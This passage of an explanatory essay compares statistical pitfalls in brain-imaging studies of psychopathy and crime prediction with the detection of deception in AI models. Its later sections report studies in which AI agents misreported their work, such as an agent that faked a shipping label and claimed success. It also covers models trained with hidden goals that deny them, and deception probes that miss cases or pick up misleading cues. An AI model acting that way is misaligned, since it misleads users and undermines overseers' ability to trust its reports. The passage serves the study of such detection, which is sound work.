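| dmPFC | 433 | 368 | 34 | 31 |

The significant results also varied in location. The researchers drew a sphere around each of 22 coordinates where studies had reported vmPFC differences related to total psychopathy scores. Only seven spheres lay mostly within the vmPFC. Others lay mostly in white matter or neighboring parts of the cortex.

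Most findings were null, whether researchers measured psychopathy with the PCL-R or a questionnaire. Null results were somewhat less common in experiments that asked people to empathize with someone. However, there were only ten such experiments, and three of those with significant results came from one research group and probably included some of the same prisoners.

In their count, Deming and colleagues did not examine connections between regions or record whether each study accounted for drug use or childhood adversity. Some studies also contributed many more tests than others. One deception experiment with 16 participants supplied 50 of the 455 vmPFC tests, all of them null.

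### What small studies can detect

Besides missing many real effects, small studies almost always exaggerate the ones they do detect.

Suppose researchers scan 25 people and calculate the correlation between amygdala volume and PCL-R score. By the usual standard, the result is significant if chance alone would produce a correlation at least as strong, in either direction, less than 5 percent of the time. The smallest correlation that qualifies is

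r = t / √(t² + n − 2)

where n is the number of people and t is a threshold from a statistical table, about 2.07 for 25 people. This gives 2.07 / √(4.28 + 23), or about 0.40.

Suppose the true correlation is 0.10. About 7 of every 100 such studies would find a significant positive correlation, and all 7 would report a value of 0.40 or more, at least four times the true value. About one more would find a significant correlation in the wrong direction. If journals publish only the significant results, readers will see strong effects that sometimes contradict each other.

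The table below shows how the chance of a significant result grows with sample size if the true correlation is 0.10. For comparison, the last column gives the share of vmPFC activity tests in the 2024 review that were significant, for studies with about the same average sample size.

| People in the study | Smallest significant correlation | Chance of a significant result | Significant vmPFC tests |
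|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 0.42 | 7% | 6% (smallest third of studies) |
| 63 | 0.25 | 12% | 11% (all studies) |
| 123 | 0.18 | 20% | 18% (largest third of studies) |
| 783 | 0.07 | 80% | no comparable group |

The match is only rough evidence, because the studies varied widely in size and many compared groups instead of calculating correlations. Still, the high rate of null findings is about what we would expect if psychopathy were weakly related to vmPFC activity. If there were no relationship and researchers reported every test, about 5 percent of the tests would be significant regardless of study size.

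The directions of the results fit less well. If the true correlation were −0.10 in every study, only about one in 40 significant results from studies of 63 people would point the wrong way, but 15 of the 49 significant vmPFC results did. The relationship might change direction from one task to another, or researchers might have reported chance findings selectively. The structural results also suggest that larger samples may not solve the problem. For the dmPFC, null findings were more common in the largest third of structural studies (96.7 percent) than in the smallest third (91.7 percent).

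### What the review articles left out

Most psychologists, lawyers and judges learn about this research from reviews. Jalava, Griffiths and colleagues (2021), in *Is the Psychopathic Brain an Artifact of Coding Bias?*, tested whether reviews had described the structural evidence accurately. They use "coding bias" to mean that reviewers tend to extract a study's positive findings and leave out its null ones. It differs from citation bias, in which reviewers leave out whole studies.

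They found 38 original studies that used structural MRI and the PCL-R or its short version. For each study, they listed the brain regions the researchers had said they would examine, then checked the results for each region. If a region appeared in the introduction but not in the results, they counted it as a null result. They also did a similar count for 45 reviews of the same literature.

| | Effects counted | Null |
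|---|---|---|
| Original studies | 791 | 507 (64.1%) |
| Reviews | 1,001 | 90 (9.0%) |
| Original studies, amygdala only | 13 | 6 (46.2%) |
| Reviews, amygdala only | 116 | 3 (2.6%) |

The amygdala results are the most revealing because the amygdala is central to the main theories, so reviewers' emphasis on positive results can't be explained by their ignoring irrelevant regions. Of the 13 original results, four showed a smaller amygdala, one showed a larger one, and two showed other differences. Reviewers repeated the positive results so often that these 13 findings led to 116 mentions, almost all positive.

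Jalava and colleagues checked several other explanations. One study accounted for 312 of the 791 effects, but excluding it raised the share of null findings only slightly, to 67.9 percent. Excluding exploratory studies also made little difference. Null findings had become less common over time in both the original studies and the reviews, so the reviews did not report fewer of them simply because they covered an earlier period when null findings were rarer. Systematic reviews, which follow an explicit search procedure, were no more accurate than others. By their count, even the review by Johanson and colleagues, which called the evidence mixed, reported only 3 null findings among 81 structural effects.

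Fifteen of the reviews made recommendations for criminal justice, such as using brain scans to assess responsibility or predict crime. All 15 concluded that the evidence supported a biological basis for psychopathy. Lawyers have already presented brain scans of people with psychopathy at death penalty hearings. One review, by Plodowski and colleagues in 2009, did fully describe the null findings, which made up 18 of its 39 effects.

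The exact percentages depend on how researchers count. A study that searches the whole brain and lists only the regions that differ has no obvious number of null findings, and Jalava and colleagues recorded one such study as 19 positive effects out of 19. They were also not neutral, since three of them co-wrote the skeptical 2024 review. But no plausible change in the counting rules would close the gap between 64 and 9 percent.

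The reviewers were not necessarily dishonest. Jalava and colleagues suggest that some expected to find abnormalities and looked harder for them, that later reviewers copied the habits of earlier ones, and that journals may prefer reviews with a clear conclusion. The original researchers also put some null findings in supplementary tables, where they were easy to miss, and didn't report others at all.

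### Choosing regions and selecting the best result

Some bias arises before anyone writes a review. In a region-of-interest analysis, researchers test only a few regions instead of the whole brain. Choosing the amygdala before seeing the data is a sensible way to avoid thousands of unnecessary tests, but it can still leave many options. Researchers could test the left or right amygdala, compare any of three pairs of conditions, and use the total PCL-R score or either of its two factors, which makes 18 possible tests. If the tests were independent and psychopathy had no effect, there would be a 60 percent chance that at least one was significant at the 0.05 level. Readers shown only a significant result could not tell that it was a false positive.

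Circular analysis is a related mistake in which researchers use the same data to select a result and to measure its strength. Scanning software divides the brain into small cubes called voxels. Suppose researchers scan 25 people, measure 1,000 voxels that contain only random noise, and pick the voxel whose activity correlates most strongly with PCL-R scores. That correlation will typically be above 0.6, so if they report it as the strength of the relationship, they will be reporting a strong relationship where none exists. In 2009 Edward Vul and colleagues argued that this practice explained many surprisingly high correlations between brain activity and personality. Researchers can avoid the mistake by selecting the voxel in one group of people and measuring the correlation in another.

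Reverse inference is a mistake in interpreting results, in which researchers infer a mental state from an active brain region, such as fear from activity in the amygdala. The more often the region is active for other reasons, the weaker the inference. Suppose one experiment in ten causes fear, and the amygdala responds in 60 percent of those experiments and 30 percent of the rest. In 1,000 experiments, it would respond in 60 with fear and 270 without, so only 18 percent of its responses would occur in experiments that cause fear.

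Jalava and colleagues describe another version of this mistake, taking brain differences as proof that psychopathy is a valid diagnosis. Almost any two groups that behave differently will also differ somewhere in the brain, so finding a difference does not show that the researchers divided people into the right groups.

### Two recent positive studies

The best evidence for a real difference comes from *Cortical Structure in Relation to Empathy and Psychopathy in 800 Incarcerated Men* (Radecki, Maurer and colleagues, 2026). Kiehl's group took a mobile scanner to American prisons. The analysis covers 804 men, enough to detect a correlation of 0.10 in a single test about 80 percent of the time. The researchers divided the cortex into 360 regions and measured the thickness and surface area of each. Most earlier studies had measured volume, which is roughly thickness multiplied by area.

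Men with higher scores on Factor 1 of the PCL-R, which covers manipulation and callousness, had a larger surface area in 103 of the 360 regions, and no region showed the reverse. Men with higher scores on Factor 2, which covers impulsive and antisocial conduct, had a larger surface area in only three regions. The results for thickness were less consistent. In men who scored higher on Factor 1, 16 regions were thicker and 6 were thinner. All of these counts are corrected for the number of regions.

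Radecki and colleagues also tested their model on men it had not been trained on, which few earlier studies had done. According to a 2025 preprint of the study, they trained the model on 644 men to estimate Factor 1 scores from surface area, then tested it on the other 160. It accounted for about 8 percent of the variation in those 160 men's scores, with an uncertainty range of 2 to 13 percent. This is good evidence of a real but weak statistical relationship. Using the model would reduce the typical error in estimating a man's score from about 3.6 points to 3.5.

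The researchers had expected the opposite, less surface area, because earlier studies had reported smaller volumes. They compared prisoners with other prisoners, so the difference is not simply one between prisoners and the general public, and it remained after they accounted for race and drug use. But all the men came from one research program, and nobody has yet repeated the finding elsewhere. The study measured only the cortex, so it provides no evidence about the amygdala.

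The preprint's explanation of the finding is less convincing. The enlarged regions overlapped more with areas that other studies had linked to sharing people's emotions than with areas linked to understanding their thoughts. Radecki and colleagues suggest that the enlargement could underlie reduced empathy in psychopathy. This is a reverse inference, and their data do not support it, since they analyzed two parts of an empathy questionnaire and surface area was unrelated to the men's scores on either. They reply that prisoners may not describe their own empathy accurately.

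The other study, *Associations of brain structure with psychopathy* (Pieperhoff, Hofhansel and colleagues, 2025), is much smaller. It compared 39 German men who scored at least 20 on the PCL-R with 39 men recruited through public advertisements. The researchers used a detailed brain atlas and tested a small region only if the larger region around it had already shown an effect.

On average, the men with high scores had 1.45 percent less brain volume. The cortex as a whole was also smaller, but differences in more specific regions, including the amygdala, were not significant after correction for multiple tests. Among the 39 men with high scores, higher Factor 2 scores were associated with smaller volumes in parts of the thalamus and brainstem. No association with Factor 1 was significant after correction.

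The two studies therefore don't confirm each other. Radecki and colleagues found more cortical surface area and a stronger link with Factor 1, while Pieperhoff and colleagues found less cortical volume and a link only with Factor 2. The studies also defined their groups differently, so a man who scored exactly 20 would have been in the psychopathic group in the German study and the low-psychopathy group in the American one. Pieperhoff and colleagues acknowledge that drug use or differences in intelligence could also explain the smaller brains in their study.

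### No brain profile, or many small differences

Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, has been one of the most persistent critics of this research and co-wrote both the 2021 and 2024 reviews. In the 2024 review, he and his coauthors propose that the simplest explanation for the results is that psychopathy has no consistent neural profile, in which case better scanners and more careful interviews will not reveal one. People can reach a score of 30 on the PCL-R with very different combinations of traits, and even the same trait might arise from different brain processes in different people.

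Other researchers think the studies have been too small. Radecki and colleagues attribute the field's poor replication record partly to small samples, and they think some of their own analyses may have lacked statistical power even with 804 men. The 2024 review also includes small samples as a serious possible explanation. Larger studies of brain activity found more significant results, and Deming and colleagues note that reliable links between personality and the brain may require thousands of participants. They consider interactions between large brain networks more promising to study than single regions. Unreliable PCL-R scores would also make real relationships look weaker.

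The evidence favors the critics on the original hypothesis. If a weak amygdala response or a small vmPFC were typical of psychopathy, two decades of studies should at least have found differences in the same direction, and they have not. The critics' broader claim, that psychopathy has no neural profile at all, is harder to defend after a study in which surface area predicted the scores of men whose data had not been used to fit the model. That study gives the original theories little support, however, because none of them predicted the difference it found. Researchers could now specify the 103 regions and the expected direction in advance, then test them in prisoners from another country. A real difference would keep its direction in the new sample, even if it became smaller, rather than mostly disappearing as a chance finding would.

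### The dead salmon and the random network

The best-known demonstration of false positives in brain imaging used a dead Atlantic salmon. In 2009 Craig Bennett and colleagues put the fish in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. They tested each voxel for a change in signal while the photographs were on display. Sixteen of 8,064 voxels passed a threshold that random noise passes once in a thousand tests, and some formed a cluster in the salmon's brain.

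Noise alone would produce about eight such voxels on average. When the researchers corrected for the number of tests, none remained significant. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 8,064 voxels, keeping the overall chance of a false positive below 5 percent would require a threshold of about 6 in a million for each voxel.

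Interpretability researchers can run far more tests. If they tested each of the 2.1 million entries in the GPT-4o dictionary described earlier at a significance threshold of one in a thousand, about 2,100 would pass by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that the problem is widespread and that correcting for multiple tests solves only the easiest part of it.

The paper's demonstration uses BERT, an early language model from Google, with random weights, so the network has learned nothing about language. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged its activations over each sentence. Many patterns in the activations correlated with whether the review was positive, at least before correction for multiple tests. A probe trained on the activations also classified the reviews better than chance, even on sentences left out of its training.

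A random network still turns different words into different activations, so the probe can learn that the activations for "awful" usually come from negative reviews. The text already contained this information, and the probe learned to connect it with sentiment. The probe's accuracy is not due to chance, so a larger set of sentences would not correct the mistake of concluding that the network computes sentiment.

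Other methods share this problem with probes. The paper cites studies in which sparse autoencoders, methods that highlight the most important parts of an input, and searches for the circuit responsible for a behavior produced plausible results on random networks. Causal experiments therefore do not automatically solve the problem.

To control for this, researchers can run the same analysis on copies of the network with random weights. Suppose a probe for deception is 85 percent accurate on a trained model and averages 72 percent on random copies. Its accuracy on the trained model is 35 percentage points higher than guessing, which would be right half the time, but only 13 points higher than its average on the random copies. If the probe is more accurate on the trained model than on each of 20 random copies, this would happen by chance about once in 21 attempts, which is just enough to count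 as significant.

But this control is too weak for claims about misalignment. Almost any trained model represents tone, topic and grammar better than a random network does, so a probe labeled "deception" could pass the test even if it actually detects rudeness. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes the random network as a low bar and recommends other comparisons, such as randomizing only one part of the model, shuffling the labels or using a partly trained version. For emergent misalignment, the harmless fine-tuned models suggested earlier would be a stricter comparison.

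According to the paper, a more fundamental problem is that several incompatible explanations may fit all the experiments researchers have run on a model. In the self-repair experiments, for example, other components took over when researchers removed one, so more than one component could support the same behavior. A researcher who finds one sufficient circuit may wrongly call it the mechanism. More data of the same kind would not help. Researchers would need to either run new interventions for which the explanations predict different results or report all the explanations that remain.

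An opposing view is that these problems belong to particular methods and that better methods will fix them. The paper responds that many of the improvements so far, such as random baselines and limits on probe complexity, are themselves statistical safeguards that researchers have introduced one at a time. Its argument does not cover exploratory work meant to suggest hypotheses rather than test them.

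### Safeguards in interpretability research

Some studies of misaligned models use safeguards that early studies of psychopathy lacked. Nadaf chose the persona subspace before the harmful fine-tuning and compared it with random subspaces. Haseeb and Tahir selected attention heads with one set of questions and tested them on new prompts. By contrast, Wang and colleagues found a latent that perfectly separated misaligned models from aligned ones, but this result was partly circular because they had used most of those misaligned models to choose the latent.

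Preregistration is less established. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists it among the practices that could help the field build reliable knowledge over time, along with standard measures of effect size and open sharing of recorded activations. Preregistration matters because interpretability experiments are quick to repeat. In an afternoon, a researcher can try ten layers, five ways of averaging activations and four sets of prompts, which makes 200 versions of the same analysis. Unless the researcher reports how many versions they tried, readers cannot judge how surprising the best result is.

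Researchers don't always report null findings. Nadaf did report the null result for insecure code, although it complicates the study's main account. But nobody can tell from published papers how many candidate directions had no effect when researchers steered with them. A count like the one by Jalava and colleagues would require researchers to record their failed attempts.

Held-out tests are the easiest safeguard to adopt, because researchers can write new prompts with little effort. But testing on new prompts can show only that a finding holds for the same model. A claim about misaligned models in general needs a sample of models, just as a claim about psychopathy needs a sample of people rather than repeated scans of one person. Haseeb and Tahir had a sample of three models, all fine-tuned from the same original model.

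## From group differences to judging one person or one model

Radecki and colleagues found that cortical surface area was related to psychopathy in 804 prisoners, but knowing a man's surface area hardly improved the estimate of his psychopathy score. Parole boards, judges and AI developers have to assess individual cases, such as whether a particular prisoner will reoffend or a particular model is deceiving its user. Most group differences are too small to support such assessments, even when the statistical evidence for them is strong.

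### Overlapping groups

Suppose that prisoners with psychopathy score, on average, half a standard deviation higher on some brain measure than other prisoners. (The standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between one person's score and the average.) With 100 men in each group, this difference would usually be highly statistically significant. But if you picked one man from each group at random, the man with psychopathy would have the higher score only 64 percent of the time. The best cutoff, halfway between the two averages, would put 60 percent of the men in the right group, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. Scanning 10,000 men instead of 200 would measure the difference more precisely, but the groups would overlap just as much.

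Functional MRI also has trouble reliably measuring the pattern that distinguishes one person from another. Duke Today (2020) describes a reanalysis led by the neuroscientist Ahmad Hariri, who concluded that these scans are still good for finding which brain structures a group of people uses for a task, but "highly suspect" as a basis for conclusions about one person's brain. These measurement errors largely cancel out in a group average but remain in each person's result.

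### Sensitivity, false alarms and AUROC

A detector gives each case a score and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. Its sensitivity is the share of bad cases that set off an alarm, and its false-positive rate is the share of good cases that do. Lowering the threshold raises both. The base rate is the share of bad cases among all cases tested.

Researchers often summarize a detector by its AUROC, the area under a curve that plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate at every threshold. *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* explains it, for prisoners, as the probability that a randomly chosen reoffender scores higher than a randomly chosen person who did not reoffend. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. In the example above, the AUROC is 0.64. Because AUROC depends only on how the detector ranks cases, it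 does not show what share of alarms will be correct when bad cases are rare.

Accuracy, the share of all predictions that are correct, can mislead even more. In *The role of intimate partner violence perpetrators' resting state functional connectivity* (2024), a model based on brain connectivity was 75 percent accurate at predicting who would reoffend in the year after treatment, but it identified none of the reoffenders. Based on the published figures, predicting that nobody would reoffend would have been about 84 percent accurate.

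### Anterior cingulate activity and rearrest

The best-known attempt to predict crime from brain activity is *Neuroprediction of future rearrest* (2013), in which Aharoni, Vincent and colleagues scanned 96 men before their release from prison in New Mexico. The men watched letters flash on a screen for a quarter of a second each. They had to press a button for every X, which made up 84 percent of the letters, but not for any K. The researchers measured how much more active the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex was when a man wrongly pressed for a K than when he correctly pressed for an X. This region helps people notice their mistakes and adjust, so a weak response might indicate poor impulse control.

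The researchers then followed the men for up to four years. Police rearrested 60 percent of the men in the half with less cingulate activity and 46 percent of those in the other half. People often summarize the study as showing that low activity doubles the risk of rearrest, a figure that comes from a statistical model of how soon men were rearrested, after adjusting for other risk factors.

The scan would have been little help to a parole board. The raw percentages correspond to about 29 rearrests among the 48 men with low activity and 22 among the 48 with high activity. If a board had used low activity to predict rearrest, it would have identified about 57 percent of the men who were rearrested and wrongly flagged about 42 percent of those who were not. Its predictions would have been right about 57 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent if it had predicted that every man would be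 rearrested.

Even those figures are optimistic, because they come from the same men in whom the researchers found the relationship. In *How well can we predict future criminal acts from fMRI data?* (2013), the neuroscientist Russell Poldrack used the published data to test how well the model predicted rearrest in men it had not been fitted to. He fitted it to 90 percent of the men, tested it on the remaining 10 percent, and rotated the groups until every man had been in a test group. He repeated this procedure 100 times.

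Poldrack reproduced the original statistical effect and tested how much it improved prediction. He measured error with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. Perfect predictions score 0, and predicting a 50 percent chance for everyone scores 0.25. Giving every man the same forecast scored 0.214. Adding cingulate activity lowered this to 0.207, and adding age as well lowered it to 0.203. Poldrack called the gain "exceedingly small" and noted that a cheaper measure might provide as much.

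*Multimodal imaging measures predict rearrest* (Steele, Claus and colleagues, 2015) reported a much more impressive result in 45 men, 24 of whom were rearrested. The researchers combined the scans with electrical recordings from the scalp. Men with a larger electrical response shortly after a mistake and less cingulate activity were at the greatest risk of rearrest. The best model was 83 percent accurate when the researchers predicted each man's outcome after fitting the model to the other 44.

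All 45 men came from the original 96, so this was not an independent replication. With so few men, an accuracy of 83 percent is compatible with a true value of about 70 to 91 percent. The researchers also tried three statistical methods with four combinations of measures, and the best of many results tends to be partly due to luck. *Neuroprediction and A.I. in Forensic Psychiatry and Criminal Justice* (Tortora, Meynen and colleagues, 2020) cites a recommendation to use at least several hundred people for such predictions.

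### The test on new prisoners

In *The Neuroprediction of Recidivism* (2021), a dissertation supervised by Aharoni, Corey Allen tested the original model on 290 men and 248 women who were not in the first study. The model included age at release and both factors of the PCL-R. Allen then checked whether cingulate activity improved the predictions.

In men, cingulate activity had no significant relationship with rearrest within four years of release, whether for felonies in general, nonviolent felonies or violent felonies. Each of these analyses included about twice as many men as the original study. Age and PCL-R scores did help to predict felony rearrest.

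In women, cingulate activity did predict rearrest for nonviolent felonies, but women with more activity were at higher risk, the opposite of the pattern in men. The p-value was 0.046 in a one-tailed test, which looks for an effect in only one direction. A two-tailed test would have given about 0.09, which is not significant by the usual standard. Allen, Aharoni and colleagues (2022) later published the finding as *Hemodynamic activity in the limbic system predicts reoffending in women*. Allen cites earlier evidence that cingulate activity relates to impulsivity differently in the two sexes, so the reversal may be real, but it cannot confirm a theory based on men.

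The table shows how much adding cingulate activity improved a model that already included age and PCL-R scores. The first row, a 2014 follow-up by Aharoni's team, also comes from Allen.

| People tested | AUROC without brain activity | AUROC with brain activity |
|---|---|---|
| Original men, 2014 analysis | 0.68 | Over 0.75 |
| Original men, brain region redefined from 442 other prisoners | 0.676 | 0.715 |
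| 248 new women, nonviolent felonies | 0.681 | 0.695 |
| 290 new men | Not reported | No significant contribution |

The benefit shrinks as the test becomes more independent. Other biological measures may do better. *Neuroscience informed risk assessment and management in forensic mental healthcare* (2026) describes a study in which accuracy rose from 68–75 percent to 72–80 percent when researchers added biological measures to prior convictions, cannabis use and aggression. Tortora and colleagues describe another study in which estimates of how old each prisoner's brain looked improved predictions. But scans should be compared with facts that cost nothing to collect, such as age. Allen cites a government report in which 67.6 percent of offenders released at 21 or younger were rearrested within eight years, compared with 13.4 percent of those released at 65 or older.

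### Predictions of dangerousness in court

In 2020, Tortora and colleagues still treated brain-based prediction of reoffending as something courts might use someday. Lawyers have presented brain scans at death penalty hearings, but courts have much more experience with predictions of dangerousness made without scans, and that experience is not encouraging. The Marshall Project's *A Dangerous Brain* (2018) recounts the case of Thomas Barefoot, whom a Texas jury convicted of killing a police officer in 1978. Two psychiatrists called him a "criminal psychopath" and told the jury there was a "one hundred percent and absolute chance" that he would be violent again, and the jury sentenced him to death.

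In 1983, the Supreme Court upheld the use of testimony predicting long-term violence in the case of Thomas Barefoot, whom Texas executed the following year. The American Psychiatric Association had told the court that such predictions were wrong at least two times in three, but the court reasoned that juries could weigh the testimony after hearing the other side.

Modern risk assessments are better than the testimony against Barefoot, but Tortora and colleagues report that roughly half of the people these assessments classify as high-risk are not. Low-risk classifications are usually correct. Tortora and colleagues also suggest that brain data might reduce bias, since scans do not contain the prejudices found in police files. That is doubtful as long as researchers train models to predict rearrest, which depends on where police patrol and whom they stop as well as on who commits crimes.

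Allen thinks brain measures raise fewer legal difficulties when they could help a prisoner, such as in decisions about early parole or treatment. Using them against a defendant would raise questions about due process and self-incrimination.

### Why rare cases produce mostly false alarms

Even a much better detector can be wrong in most of its alarms. Bayes' formula gives the probability that a case is bad once it has set off an alarm. If s is the sensitivity, f the false-positive rate and b the base rate, then

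P(bad | alarm) = (s × b) / [s × b + f × (1 − b)]

The top line is the share of all cases that are bad and set off an alarm. The bottom line adds the good cases that also do. Suppose a detector catches 57 percent of bad cases with false alarms for 2 percent of good ones, and 1 case in 1,000 is bad:

(0.57 × 0.001) / [0.57 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.999] = 0.028

Only about 3 percent of the alarms are correct. The table shows what the same detector would do with 100,000 cases at different base rates.

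| Base rate | Bad cases | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 50,000 | 28,500 | 1,000 | 97% |
| 1 in 10 | 10,000 | 5,700 | 1,800 | 76% |
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 570 | 1,980 | 22% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 57 | 1,998 | 3% |

The detector is still useful in the last row. A reviewer who checked only the 2,055 alarms would find 57 of the 100 bad cases after reading about 2 percent of the material. But the other 1,998 alarms would be false, so it would be a serious mistake to treat an alarm as proof that a case is bad.

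Cingulate activity is a poor predictor because it does not clearly separate the men who were rearrested from those who were not. Rearrest was common in the original study, at about half of the men, so a detector like the one in the table would have been right in 97 percent of its alarms. Cingulate activity would have identified the same share of rearrested men, but with a false-positive rate of 42 percent instead of 2 percent. Deception probes, by contrast, separate cases well but may have to find very rare ones.

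### Deception probes in 2026

In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested probes on AI agents doing everyday tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment apps. The researchers put the agents under pressure, for example by sending an order from an authority or corrupting a file. They then used another AI model to compare what each agent told the user with what it had done. In one task, an agent had to forward a return label it could not read. It wrote its own text file, gave it the label's filename and reported that it had sent the printable label. It received a higher score for completing the task than an agent that admitted the problem.

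Deception varied greatly among the nine models. The judge found it in none of Claude Opus 5's 472 runs, 1.7 percent of GPT-6 Astra's and 24.8 percent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

The researchers trained a probe to detect outright false claims and tested it on 37 deceptive runs and 295 others by Gemini models. Its AUROC was 0.979. It caught 18.9 percent of the deceptive runs when the threshold was set for 1 percent false alarms, 56.8 percent at 2 percent, and all of them at 5 percent. A detector can have an excellent AUROC and still miss most bad cases at the strict thresholds needed when bad cases are rare. These percentages are imprecise because there were only 37 deceptive runs. The 56.8 percent figure represents 21 runs, and the true rate could plausibly be from 41 to 71 percent.

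Zhang and colleagues also calculated these percentages on different bases, counting catches per run but false alarms per turn. A run averaged 16 turns. If false alarms occurred independently at 2 percent of turns, about 28 percent of honest runs would contain at least one, but they probably cluster in a few runs. If the AUROC was calculated per run, as the sample sizes suggest, no more than about 5 percent of honest runs can have set off an alarm at this threshold. Either way, if 1 run in 1,000 were deceptive, the worked example's result, in which 3 percent of alarms are correct, is close to the best this probe could do.

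The probe also read the activations of a different model from the one that was deceiving the user. The researchers ran the Gemini transcripts through a smaller open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained the probe on that model's activations. This is more like scanning the brain of a juror who is listening to the testimony than scanning the brain of the witness.

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) mostly read the activations of the model under test. They trained probes on 152,980 transcripts, about half of which contained a statement the model had reason to believe was false. They tested the probes on agents told to pursue a hidden side task while doing ordinary work. After each action, the researchers added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores when the model answered "Yes" and when it answered "No".

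On two sets of tasks, the best probes had AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best text monitors, which are language models that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning. The gap was much larger at a strict threshold that allowed 1 percent false alarms, where the best probe for one large model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than the main text monitor did. Probes also take far less compute to run. However, the researchers set each threshold on the same data they used to measure performance, and they warn that false positives may be a problem in realistic use.

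The same study tested the probe on two models, only one of which had been trained to have a hidden goal. Both models gave the same denial of having that goal, so a monitor that reads only text could not tell the lie from the honest denial. The probe distinguished them with an AUROC of 0.995. Across eight models with hidden goals, though, the probe did no better than a simpler method, which compares how likely the model is to admit having answered untruthfully with how likely it is to deny it. The median AUROC was 0.908 for the probe and 0.913 for the simpler method.

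One of those models had a hidden goal only when talking to business customers. The probe caught 94 percent of its false denials to them but flagged only 2 percent of its denials to other users. The low rate for other users is arguably correct, since the model did not have the goal in those conversations, but it also means that the probe detected what the model was representing at the time rather than a disposition.

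### Different kinds of lie

Probes do less well on kinds of deception they were not trained on. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes by giving the 9-billion-parameter model Gemma 2 the same factual statements under instructions to be honest or dishonest. On ten sets of deceptive and honest answers, the standard probe had an average AUROC of 0.689, and the best single alternative reached 0.721. Picking the best probe for each set raised the average to 0.797.

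They conclude that developers should decide which kind of deception worries them most and choose a probe to match. The last figure makes the evidence for this look stronger than it is, because the researchers chose the best probes using the same data they reported results on. But the differences between sets were large. When pressure led the model to contradict facts it knew, the standard probe scored 0.374, which means it usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies. A probe trained with instructions about lying under pressure scored 0.697.

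*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) reports a similar gap in a larger model. Simple probes averaged an AUROC of 0.47, slightly worse than chance, on kinds of lie they had not been trained on, compared with 0.93 for probes trained and tested on the same kind. The activations therefore contained the necessary information, but the probes that failed had learned a different signal.

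von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, identified some of what probes learn instead. They asked three models to play characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. Most earlier probes seemed to distinguish the characters' false answers from the models' normal, true ones, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94. But the instructions alone were enough to tell these answers apart, since only the false ones followed an instruction to play a character. When the researchers put the true and false answers after the same role-play instruction, some probes fell below chance. One dropped from 0.901 to 0.328.

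In another test, the instruction was to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. Almost every earlier probe rated a wrong sum in square brackets as more truthful than the correct sum in other brackets. These probes had partly learned to detect whether the model was following instructions. A new probe, whose training data included correct answers that broke instructions, scored at least 0.976 in both versions of the role-play test. But the researchers designed both the probe and the tests, and they expect that other misleading cues remain.

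It is also debatable whether a model that plays a flat-earther at a user's request is lying. Von Klinski and colleagues count the answer as a lie because it contradicts what the model would normally say, and it could mislead a user. A developer looking for models that deceive on their own initiative might call an alarm on that answer a false positive.

These results conflict less with *Telling FIBS* than they seem to. Natarajan and colleagues trained each probe on about 200 facts. Hollinsworth and colleagues used hundreds of times as many examples, from 28 sources, and found that performance kept improving with more data and was much worse on the smallest models. Some of the apparent variety of deception may therefore come from narrow training data. But Hollinsworth and colleagues looked only for statements a model believes to be false, which leaves out misleading silence. When Zhang and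 colleagues included concealment and evasive wording, the share of deceptive runs caught at a 2 percent false alarm rate fell from 56.8 to 35.9 percent.

### Comparing probes with brain measures

Probes separate cases far better than any brain measure of psychopathy. Brain surface area accounted for about 8 percent of the variation in callousness scores among new prisoners, equivalent to an AUROC of roughly 0.63 for telling men above the median from those below it. The best probes have AUROCs above 0.98.

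However, researchers caused most of the behavior that the probes detected. They told agents to pursue side tasks, trained models to have hidden goals or put them under unusual pressure. The most natural test in *Telling FIBS* used false answers that models from Chinese developers give to politically sensitive questions. The probes had AUROCs of at least 0.98 for all but the smallest model. But the researchers kept only answers that a judge considered clearly true or clearly false, which made the task easier. Prisoners would also be easier to tell apart if a study included only those with very high or very low PCL-R scores.

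Aharoni and colleagues also had a harder task. They tried to predict events up to four years away, whereas a probe detects a lie while the model is telling it or shortly afterwards. A closer counterpart to their study would be a probe that used a model's activations today to predict whether it would deceive someone in a different task next month.

Developers can, however, use many uncertain alarms to estimate how often a model deceives people. If they know the detector's sensitivity and false-positive rate, they can rearrange the arithmetic above:

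base rate = (alarm rate − f) / (s − f)

If the detector in the worked example raised alarms in 5 percent of a model's runs, the estimated rate of deception would be (0.05 − 0.02) / (0.57 − 0.02), or 5.5 percent, but we wouldn't know which runs were deceptive. This estimate is unreliable when deception is rare. A model that deceived users in 1 run in 1,000 would set off alarms in 2.06 percent of runs, compared with 2 percent for an honest model, so a tiny error in the assumed false-positive rate would hide the difference.

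### The cost of a wrong verdict

Releasing a prisoner who then reoffends may lead to a victim's death. But holding a prisoner who would have obeyed the law takes years of his life, and the mistake tends to stay hidden because he never gets the chance to prove it. Courts therefore have reason to demand strong evidence before punishing someone for what he might do, and a brain scan that only slightly improves an estimate of that risk does not provide it.

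A false alarm about a model usually wastes a reviewer's time or interrupts a task, though it could also lead a company to abandon a useful model. A missed case may do more harm with a model than with one prisoner, because many people use the same model at once. It can therefore make sense to investigate alarms even when nearly all of them are false. If about 3 percent of alarms are correct, there are about 35 false alarms for every real case, so checking every alarm is worthwhile if finding one real case justifies about 36 reviews. Shutting down a model or punishing a person on the same evidence would be much harder to justify.

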